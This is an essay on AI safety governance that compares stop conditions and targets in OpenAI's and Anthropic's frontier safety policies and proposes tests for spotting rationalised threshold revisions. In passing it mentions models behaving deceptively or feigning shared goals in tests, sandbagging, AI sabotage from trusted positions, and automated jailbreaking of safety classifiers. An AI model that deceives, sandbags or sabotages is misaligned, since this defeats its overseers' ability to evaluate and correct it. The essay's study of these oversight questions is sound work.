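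### Thresholds for every developer

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits in an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

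The first principle goes further than the Preparedness Framework because it would limit even a perfectly aligned system, on the grounds that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Shared standards would also address Anthropic's competition argument for dropping its commitment, since careful developers would no longer fall behind careless ones. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI cites its September pause as an example of a sacrifice it made without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

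As a basis for the thresholds, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If a model gives a whole text the probability P and divides it into N units, called tokens, then:

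perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Developers can't simply compare their perplexity figures, partly because the formula depends on how many tokens each model divides the text into. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2^(−300). If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(300/100), or 8. If the second divides it into 150, its perplexity is 2^(300/150), or 4. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by agreeing on the text and the unit, but they would also have to ensure that no model had seen the text in training.

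InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is serious because developers improve such reasoning with reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI held back in August. A model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from internal code.

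The proposal contains no numbers. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. OpenAI doesn't say how to enforce the limits or what part governments should play. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment", and Altman as saying that "the details will matter a lot". Of the six parts of a stop condition, the proposal includes a possible indicator and a general idea of the response. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This statement has no threshold or date, and neither does Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely.

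Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The criticism is fair to the first principle, because the limits would rise with confidence in the safeguards and nobody has said where they would start. It is less fair to the second, which would make developers prove that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. But Astra's release depended on meeting a similar requirement, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had done so and decided that it had.

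## Do stop conditions discipline decisions better than targets?

OpenAI's framework required a halt at a set level of capability, even if the company read that requirement leniently. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced when the company withdrew its commitment to pause, sets targets, and Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one. An app that is slow to attract users is a simpler case that shows what a company loses, and may gain, by replacing stop conditions with targets.

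### A product that falls behind

Suppose a company launches an app and wants 10,000 users by month 12. At month 6 it has 1,500.

If the company has only the target, it learns that it is badly behind. It has gained 250 users a month so far and now needs about 1,420 a month. If the app spreads by word of mouth, the number of users has to grow by 37% a month to reach the target. The team may respond by advertising more or redesigning the app, but the target doesn't determine whether the team should continue. It could finish the year with 4,000 users and ask for another year without breaking any rule.

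Now suppose the company has no target and only a stop condition, which is that it will close the app if it has fewer than 2,000 users at month 6. It would close the app with 1,500 users and continue with 2,100, but if it continued, the team would have no figure to aim for in the second half of the year and might be content with 3,000.

A company that wants both can derive the threshold from the target. If it believes that 31% a month is the fastest growth it could keep up, then:

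threshold = target / (1 + fastest plausible growth)^(months left) = 10,000 / 1.31^6 ≈ 2,000

An app with fewer users than this at month 6 has no realistic chance of reaching 10,000 in time.

| Rule | 1,500 users at month 6 | 2,100 users at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | The team is behind and decides for itself what to do | The same |
| Stop condition only | The company closes the app | The team continues with nothing to aim for |
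| Both | The company closes the app | The team continues and aims for 10,000 |

A target influences how hard people work and on what, while a stop condition limits when they may continue. Suppose a company aims for its app to have 10,000 users by the end of the year and will stop the project if it has fewer than 2,000 at month 6. If the app has 1,500 users at month 6, the company stops the project whether or not it also has a target. But the target may have affected that number, because a team aiming for 10,000 has more reason to push in the first six months than one that only has to reach 2,000. If the app passes the check at month 6 but ends the year with 4,000 users, it has missed its target, and the company needs a second stop condition if it wants that to have a consequence.

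### What targets do to effort

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the theory that people perform better with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones such as "do your best". Even *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 critique of goal setting by Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman, grants that hundreds of studies in many countries have shown that such goals can raise performance. A team told to find 10,000 users will therefore probably find more than one told to find as many as it can.

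Most of this research measured how well people did the task they were given, so it could easily miss side effects. Negotiation studies, for instance, have found that challenging goals can improve an individual's performance but can also reduce the profit the two sides make together.

Another side effect is cheating. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, a 2002 conference paper by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, combined eight scenario studies with an experiment in which people solved anagrams. In the scenario studies, respondents thought that someone who had failed to meet a goal was significantly more likely to behave unethically than a similar person who had met it or was simply trying to do their best. These answers only show what people expect of others, so the laboratory evidence matters more. In *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior* (2004), the same researchers report that people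 with unmet goals did behave less ethically than people trying to do their best, whether or not reaching the goal earned them money. The effect was particularly strong among those who fell just short.

If the same is true of companies, a team that reports 10,050 users deserves a closer look than one that reports 4,000. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives examples such as executives who manipulate their accounts to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts, and college administrators who leave out weak students' scores to reach a target pass rate.

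Ordóñez and colleagues argued that researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and neglected the harm, which included distorted attitudes to risk as well as cheating. Locke and Latham replied the same year that the critics relied on anecdotes, in an article whose title asked whether the attackers of goal setting had "abandoned good scholarship". They had also already written about the pitfalls of badly chosen goals. They have a point, since stories about corporate fraud can't show how often goals lead to it. But the 2004 experiment is more than an anecdote, and hundreds of studies of performance can't show how often people cheat if the researchers didn't check for it. A later paper, *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, still describes it as an open question how organisations can use high goals to motivate people without encouraging unethical behaviour.

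### Where stop conditions go wrong

A stop condition can also tempt people to cheat, perhaps more strongly than a target does, because it can end their project, while missing a target is only embarrassing. If the app had 1,950 users in the last week of month 6, its team could give away free accounts or start counting people who signed up and never came back. The experiments on cheating tested goals rather than stop conditions, but people in real organisations have behaved like this. The helicopter programme manager reportedly cut an order to avoid a critical breach, and the bank lenders put off downgrading their borrowers. Both were trying to stay within a limit instead of dealing with the problem it was meant to reveal.

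Stop conditions also end some projects that start slowly but would have succeeded. Suppose a company launches 100 apps, 20 of which would eventually succeed, and closes every app that has fewer than 2,000 users at month 6. The rule closes 60 of the 80 apps that would have failed and five of the 20 that would have succeeded. This is better than letting all 65 continue only if closing an app that would have succeeded costs less than 12 times as much as running one that fails. For software that is cheap to run and occasionally makes a fortune, it may well cost more.

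The company can reduce these mistakes with a better indicator. An app with 1,500 users that grows by 50% a month will have about 17,000 by month 12, while one with 2,100 users that grows by 5% a month will have about 2,800. Under a rule based only on the number of users, the company would close the first and keep the second. It could instead close an app only if it has fewer than 2,000 users and is growing by less than 37% a month. But a burst of advertising can easily inflate a single month's growth, so the company would need to decide in advance how to measure it.

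Stop conditions also give people no guidance until they are close to the threshold. The manager of a weapons programme whose costs have risen by 10% knows that 25% would be a critical breach, but that doesn't help her decide what to do about the 10%. This matters more for AI developers, who have to start building safeguards well before a model crosses the threshold. A target can provide that guidance by setting a date for the safeguards.

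### Anthropic's graded goals

Anthropic's Roadmap contains targets of this kind. Anthropic (2026) says there that many of its safety goals require different departments to cooperate, and that it hopes a public deadline will act as a "forcing function" that makes them prioritize the work. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious yet achievable and promises to "openly grade" its progress.

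The current Roadmap and an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), give the following record.

| Goal | Due | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how its rules for keeping customers' data affect safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two; Anthropic announced this on 2 April |
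| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic judged on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal |
| First phase of a prototype for research under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October |
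| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside testers together | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI search them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI, or an explanation of why there is none | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
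| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic added two areas in October |

Five goals are no longer on the Roadmap, counting the security projects as one. Anthropic says it completed four and retired one.

The first completed goals are weak evidence that the Roadmap changed anyone's behaviour. Both goals due on 1 April were easy. Anthropic only had to write an internal report and start at least one project, and it had said in February that it was highly confident of doing so.

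The search for jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of success. The company pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It built a system that worked on the same eight questions as the outsiders, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days rather than the weeks or months the outsiders had taken. Anthropic had said in advance that it would compare its own findings with the outsiders', so readers know roughly what success meant. But the company also ran the comparison and judged the result, and it hasn't yet published a full account.

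The goal Anthropic retired concerned Claude's Constitution, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document up to date and used research into the models' inner workings to assess them, as planned. It tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, which was sensible because the checks had found nothing that other reviews were missing. Earlier, in July, Anthropic had reworded its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a change to the internal one. The company calls this a clarification, but it allows more time, because the 90 days now begin only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text.

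The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to discuss any missed goals in its next Risk Report. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. But the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a model when it misses a goal. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks after it retired the goal. The shortfall may have been too small to justify a delay, but Anthropic did not have to show this.

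### Who gives the grades?

Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them, and decides how much of the Roadmap to publish. Williams and Freund call this grading its own homework. All full-time employees, the board and the company's trustees can read the complete version, so somebody inside the company could object if Anthropic judged itself too generously. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had reported on a goal without checking whether the report was right.

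The experiments on cheating give some reason to worry that Anthropic might exaggerate its progress, even though its goals carry no formal penalty. People in the laboratory behaved less ethically after missing goals, even when no money was attached. A company also has more at stake than a participant in a word game, though it has more critics too.

Part of a Risk Report has already had closer scrutiny than the Roadmap. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the section as METR first received it and one that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers could therefore see what an outsider thought before the company revised its text. An outside evaluator could do the same for the Roadmap's results, for instance by repeating some of the 24 jailbreak comparisons.

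Self-reporting still has some value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because the August edition disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself. He adds that this judgment assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

### Stronger motivation or weaker limits?

Anthropic's best evidence that public commitments motivate its staff is its work on the ASL-3 safeguards. But when it announced the February revision, Anthropic explained that it had hoped the original policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. Under that policy, late safeguards would delay the product. The Roadmap keeps the public deadline but doesn't delay the product if the deadline is missed, so the success of ASL-3 doesn't show that a public deadline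 alone would have been enough.

However, a stop condition can motivate people badly if they can't meet its requirements, as Karnofsky saw at Anthropic with the levels above ASL-3. Williams and Freund add that the old policy never explained in detail how Anthropic would reach those levels. They think the Roadmap's concrete, near-term goals make it easier for outsiders to judge whether the company's plans are realistic and how much progress it has made.

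thezvi objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, and then decides whether the argument is good. This is compatible with what Williams and Freund say in the Roadmap's favour, because he is concerned with Anthropic's permission to continue and they are describing its effort. A company can work harder on safety than before and still be freer to go ahead when the work isn't finished.

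Anthropic's decisions in May show the advantages of that freedom. Ten days before the first phase of its extreme-security project was due, it postponed the deadline by four and a half months so the people involved could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. A rigid deadline would have kept them on the less useful project. On the same day, Anthropic decided not to set a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough, so the company doesn't think a public date always adds much.

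Comparing the Roadmap's dates with Anthropic's own forecast shows the disadvantages of targets. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but not its broadest security goal, which is due on 1 July 2027. If the capability arrives in February and the security work is finished in July, Anthropic could use the model for five months without the improvements and still meet its target. A stop condition would prevent Anthropic from using the model until the security improvements were in place.

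In November, Anthropic postponed its next training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The work had to reach a standard before training could begin, as under a stop condition, but Anthropic also had a date to aim for.

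According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security projects, joining dozens who had already moved. It isn't clear that the delay caused these transfers, but a company has a strong reason to staff a security project if it can't train its next model until the project is done.

Anthropic announced the delay without publishing the standard, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by publishing the standard and having its embedded evaluators confirm that the work meets it.

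### Choosing between them

A target is enough when missing it would only be disappointing. A late policy paper is no reason to halt AI development, and a research team can be bolder with uncertain work, such as automating the search for jailbreaks, if failure won't shut down the rest of the company's work. If other people will rely on the result, someone outside the team should measure it.

A stop condition works better without a target when people already push too hard, because a target adds pressure to break the stop rule. Climbers on Everest want to reach the summit whether or not anyone sets it as a target, and a trader who aims to win back her losses by Friday has a reason to move her loss limit. A stop condition also needs an indicator that people can't easily manipulate, and the harm from stopping unnecessarily must be tolerable.

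The app needs both a target and a stop condition, because the company wants the team to be ambitious but can't pay for it indefinitely. Safeguards that have to be ready before a model becomes dangerous also need both. Anthropic could keep 1 July 2027 as the target for its security improvements and add that it won't use a model that can automate its research until it has made them. The condition would have to require a level of security that Anthropic can realistically reach. Rivals might still gain ground during the delay, but a wait of a few months would set Anthropic back far less than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. In November, Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks without asking its rivals to do the same.

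## How can a justified revision be told from a rationalisation?

Anyone who keeps a stop condition for long enough will find a reason to change it, and sometimes the reason is good. The Bank of England dropped its unemployment threshold early and was probably right to. Currency traders moved their loss limits within hours, and few can have learned anything important in that time. *Post-hoc rationalisation* means finding reasons to discount a threshold after it has been crossed or missed. It is hard to recognise because the reasons for a justified revision may sound much the same.

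### Reasoning towards a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed evidence that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. Their preference affects which memories they search and how hard they look for flaws in the evidence. Because they do some real reasoning, they feel objective.

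In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was a health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The claim did not apply to men, and their caffeine consumption made no such difference.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave students a strip of paper that supposedly changed colour in saliva and could reveal an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and never changed. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer for the colour to appear, and repeated the test more often, than students who thought it meant they were healthy. Repeating a medical test is sensible, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the two groups.

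A manager who explains away a threshold may be sincere, and each of her arguments may be sound. There are five common ways to explain away a threshold, and each has a legitimate version.

| What people do | As a rationalisation | With good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the measurement | A factory manager blames the sensor whenever a pollution reading is too high, but never checks a low one | An engineer tests all the sensors on a schedule and finds one broken |
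| Redefine the threshold | The Pentagon adopts a higher cost estimate as its baseline, as it could before the 2006 reform | Congress allows for a change in the number of weapons ordered |
| Move the date | A novelist who promised to give up in June allows herself until December, as she did last year | She was in hospital for three months |
| Invoke an exception | An official finds every overspent weapon essential | One weapon really has no substitute |
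| Avoid measuring | A lender puts off downgrading a borrower so that the bank won't intervene | A team skips a test because no result could change its decision |

### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected the gas never to damage the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them.

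Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and concluded that the damage was acceptable. When erosion returned on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that hot gas had blown past the main ring in two joints. That April, a main ring failed to seal and the gas damaged the backup. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for every flight that followed.

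The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, rejected officials' claim of a safety factor of three. They had based it on the fact that gas had eroded an O-ring only a third as deeply as it would take to make the ring fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. That bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

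On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected freezing weather. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had launched. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete. The engineers had seen gas blow past an O-ring at 75°F as well as at 53°F, and had mostly compared flights with O-ring damage with each other. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern clearer, because all four launches below 65°F had damaged the rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

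In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's safety rules. She had begun her research with a suspicion similar to what many people had concluded, that managers broke the rules under pressure to keep to the schedule. But the waivers that looked like violations were a regular NASA procedure, and managers had documented and reviewed them as required. She called what had happened the *normalisation of deviance*, a process in which no single step seemed reckless to the people taking it. Each time the O-rings departed from what the designers had expected, engineers and managers analysed the damage, officially accepted it, and made it part of the standard by which they judged the next flight.

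Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the night before it, because not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months before the launch that people could die if the seals failed. But Vaughan's main finding, that NASA followed its own procedure, counts against the common defence that a revised threshold is justified because the organisation followed its procedure for changing it.

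### The outcomes that changed

Researchers running a clinical trial are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will use to judge the treatment. If they don't, they can measure many outcomes and report whichever turned out well. A useless drug tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

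The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked whether researchers kept to their plans. The team examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the pre-trial protocol if one was public, and otherwise with the trial's registry entry. On average, a paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its planned secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without saying that they were new.

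The COMPare team found discrepancies in 58 trials and wrote to the journal about each. The journals published 23 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol and registration themselves. *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed the letters about its trials but warned readers not to take COMPare's assessments as an accurate guide to a trial's quality. Its editors argued that registry entries are often incomplete and said that they themselves check protocols before publication.

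The editors have a point about the registries, and some of the changes probably had good reasons. But under CONSORT, the reporting standard that these journals endorse, the paper must state and explain any change to the outcomes. COMPare objected to undeclared changes, and readers can't learn of a change from an editor's private check.

COMPare's counts don't show why researchers changed their outcomes. An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) had earlier found more suggestive evidence by comparing the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published papers. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The odds that they fully reported a treatment outcome were more than twice as high if it was statistically significant, and honest corrections should not depend so much on the result.

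### Four tests of a revision

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any revised threshold:

1. Did people make the change before they knew the result?
2. Would they have accepted the same reason if the result had gone the other way?
3. Do all their revisions loosen the rule?
4. Did someone without a stake approve the change?

The timing test is the easiest to apply, if someone recorded the original rule and its date. A change made before anyone knows the result can't be a response to it. But failing this test doesn't prove much, because people often discover that a rule was bad only when they see the result. The Bank of England learned that its threshold was badly placed only when unemployment fell quickly. A late change needs stronger support from the other three tests.

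The reversal test comes from Kunda's work. It usually requires imagining a case that never happened, but sometimes the record contains both cases. NASA had accepted damaged seals because the damage was within past experience. But when Thiokol's engineers argued for waiting because a launch below 53°F would be outside past experience, managers found the argument too weak.

The direction test can be put into numbers. Suppose honest revisions loosen a rule half the time and rationalisations always do, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. Five honest revisions would all loosen the rule only 1 time in 32, so after seeing five that do, the observer should put the probability of rationalisation at about 97%. But people who start with a strict rule as a precaution should expect to relax it as they learn more. If 80% of honest revisions loosen such a rule, the same five revisions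 make the probability of rationalisation only about 75%. Both figures also depend on the revisions being independent, which they rarely are.

The approval test is to check who agreed to the change. Vaughan's findings show why it isn't enough to check that the procedure was followed. At NASA, the managers who reviewed the seals were also responsible for getting the shuttle launched. Investigators in a clinical trial have a stake in the outcome too, but as long as they don't know which treatment is ahead, they can change the plan without favouring either.

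### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has several times changed its threshold for AI that can do AI research. The changelog in version 3.4 of the policy and the earlier versions themselves record the changes.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously | Apply a higher safety standard |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The ability to advance AI development significantly; autonomous replication becomes a "checkpoint" | At the checkpoint, test further and speed up preparations |
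| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | At the lower level, meet ASL-3 security and argue in writing that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels; at the higher level, meet at least ASL-4 security |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its Roadmap goals; report on the risks |
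| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress, plausibly through automation | The same |

Anthropic gives reasons for most of these changes. In 2023 it made autonomous replication a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the dangers. It later decided that the ability, at the level first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the lower of the two research levels. Williams and Freund point out that the remaining level matches Anthropic's previous definition of the higher one. They add that Anthropic no longer commits to writing the argument that the lower level required, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

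In April, Anthropic reworded the definition after readers asked for clarification, and said this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In its changelog, the company wrote that the rewording involved "some substantive changes" that better reflected what it had meant.

In its July revision, Anthropic settled the harder question of whether AI would meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown. Anthropic measures progress by multiplying the growth in computing power by the gain in the efficiency of its methods. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, progress is 9-fold. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, making it 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Now suppose that computing power stops growing, so that progress without help from AI would be only 3-fold, and that research done by AI brings it back up to 9-fold. AI has doubled the pace compared with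 what it would have been, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway progress, and a steady trend may not lead to that.

That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it may be a poor warning sign. In the example, AI already does half the work behind progress, and progress would speed up sharply if computing power began to grow again.

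These changes get a mixed result on timing, one of the four tests. Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy since February 2025, long before any model came close to the lower research level. But Anthropic adopted version 3 two weeks after conceding that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached that level. The timing of the July change is difficult to judge, because Anthropic's staff can see how fast their own research is going without waiting for a test result.

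The July definition does fairly well on the reversal test. If the pace of progress doubled and nobody knew whether AI was the cause, Anthropic would treat the threshold as met as long as automation was a plausible explanation. The company therefore couldn't use doubt about the cause as a way out. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would also meet the threshold, whatever happened to the overall pace.

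Most of the revisions loosened the rule, either by raising a threshold or by requiring less once a model reached it. One partial exception was a category added in Version 3 for AI systems that could carry out sabotage from a trusted position. A model can fall into this category well before it can automate research. Anthropic would probably say that it deliberately set its first thresholds cautiously, which would make some loosening unsurprising.

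The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is more independent than a decision by management alone, but the trustees are only consulted, and the directors are responsible for a company that benefits from a looser rule.

### Which insiders count?

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard by changing only a few lines. It had promised controls against "most insider risk" in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), but in version 2.2 it promised them only against "basic insider risk".

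Anthropic's new definitions distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider had no such access, while a sophisticated insider had lasting access or could request temporary access. An employee with no talent for espionage would therefore count as sophisticated if her job let her request temporary access.

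Anthropic's argument that a jailbreak was more likely than theft by an employee applied only to chemical and biological weapons. For automated research, Anthropic gave a separate reason. It thought the danger came mainly from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

The weakest point of this revision is its timing, because Anthropic published it just before declaring that the company met the standard. By then, its staff presumably had a good idea of which insiders their security could stop. If Anthropic had fallen short, it would have had to find equally strong interim measures or, failing that, delete the model's weights.

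The reversal test gives a less clear result. Neither of Anthropic's reasons depends on how good its security was, so both could have been accepted whether that security was good or bad. But both would have been just as true in March, when Anthropic published version 2.1 with the stricter footnote. Possibly nobody had thought the question through until the standard was about to apply, and the disagreements among staff that Karnofsky recalls support this. Anthropic's policy said that the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would settle unintended ambiguities and that the company would aim to clarify them in the next update. Anthropic could have relied on a lenient reading in private, but it published the narrower scope, which at least let critics object to it.

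The direction of the change fits a pattern. The previous October, Anthropic had dropped its promise to protect ASL-2 models against *distillation*, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The approval process was the same as for the research threshold. Together, the tests justify suspicion but don't settle whether Anthropic was right about the danger. That depends on how likely theft by an insider was compared with a jailbreak, which can't be judged from the timing of the footnote.

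### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

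OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says the dangers of persuasion don't fit these criteria and many need society-wide solutions. It would instead deal with them by restricting political campaigning with its products, investigating misuse, and using its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

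Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the revision of OpenAI's framework. Some praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. thezvi objected most strongly to OpenAI no longer tracking persuasion, which had set its framework apart from its rivals'. He agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

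OpenAI changed its framework before it had rated any model High for persuasion. But it had rated several Medium, one level below, and the old rules barred it from releasing any model that remained above Medium after safeguards. It released o3, a more capable model, the day after it published the new framework. Nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 would have reached High under the old rules.

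One of OpenAI's reasons, that the danger needs a response from society, fails the reversal test. Biological weapons also need one, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework, which requires it to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model becomes Critical in biology. OpenAI still tracks biology, so the need for a wider response can't be much of a reason to stop tracking the other danger.

The argument from the criteria is stronger, though OpenAI doesn't explain which of them persuasion fails. It is hard to measure how persuasive a model would have to be to cause thousands of deaths, and propaganda usually works slowly enough for people to respond. But a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests would surely be dangerous enough. OpenAI published the criteria in the same document in which it removed the category, so it could have chosen them to fit. According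 to a footnote, Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria, which makes this less likely.

Opinion outside OpenAI is divided. Karnofsky had included persuasion among his six candidates for a tripwire a few months earlier, while Anthropic had left it out of its commitments because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. That lack of understanding would have been a reason for OpenAI to keep studying persuasion under its framework, as it chose to do with nuclear weapons, but it moved persuasion out of the framework altogether.

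The direction test counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. Version 2 dropped persuasion and moved nuclear risks to a lower tier called Research Categories, but it also added *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and made AI self-improvement a separate category. The approval test doesn't count in OpenAI's favour, because the company's own leadership decides on changes.

| Test | Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic's insider scope | OpenAI and persuasion |
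|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Partly | Probably not | Yes, but shortly before a new model |
| Same reason in reverse? | Mostly yes for the July change | Unclear | No for one reason, unclear for the other |
| All in one direction? | Mostly looser | Looser | Mixed |
| Approved without a stake? | Partly | Partly | No |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework while its models approach or cross the thresholds, so the timing will initially count against the revision.

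### Commitments nobody wrote

The four tests examine one revision at a time, so they can miss the kind of drift that Vaughan described, in which every step looks small. One proposal for catching it is the *retroactive if-then commitment*, in which developers imagine the commitments they would have written several years ago and act as if they had made them. In 2020, for instance, a cautious person might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done something like this in tests. Under the proposal, developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the developers have put them in place. This would apply even if people could dispute whether the models had really met the condition, because looking potentially dangerous would be enough.

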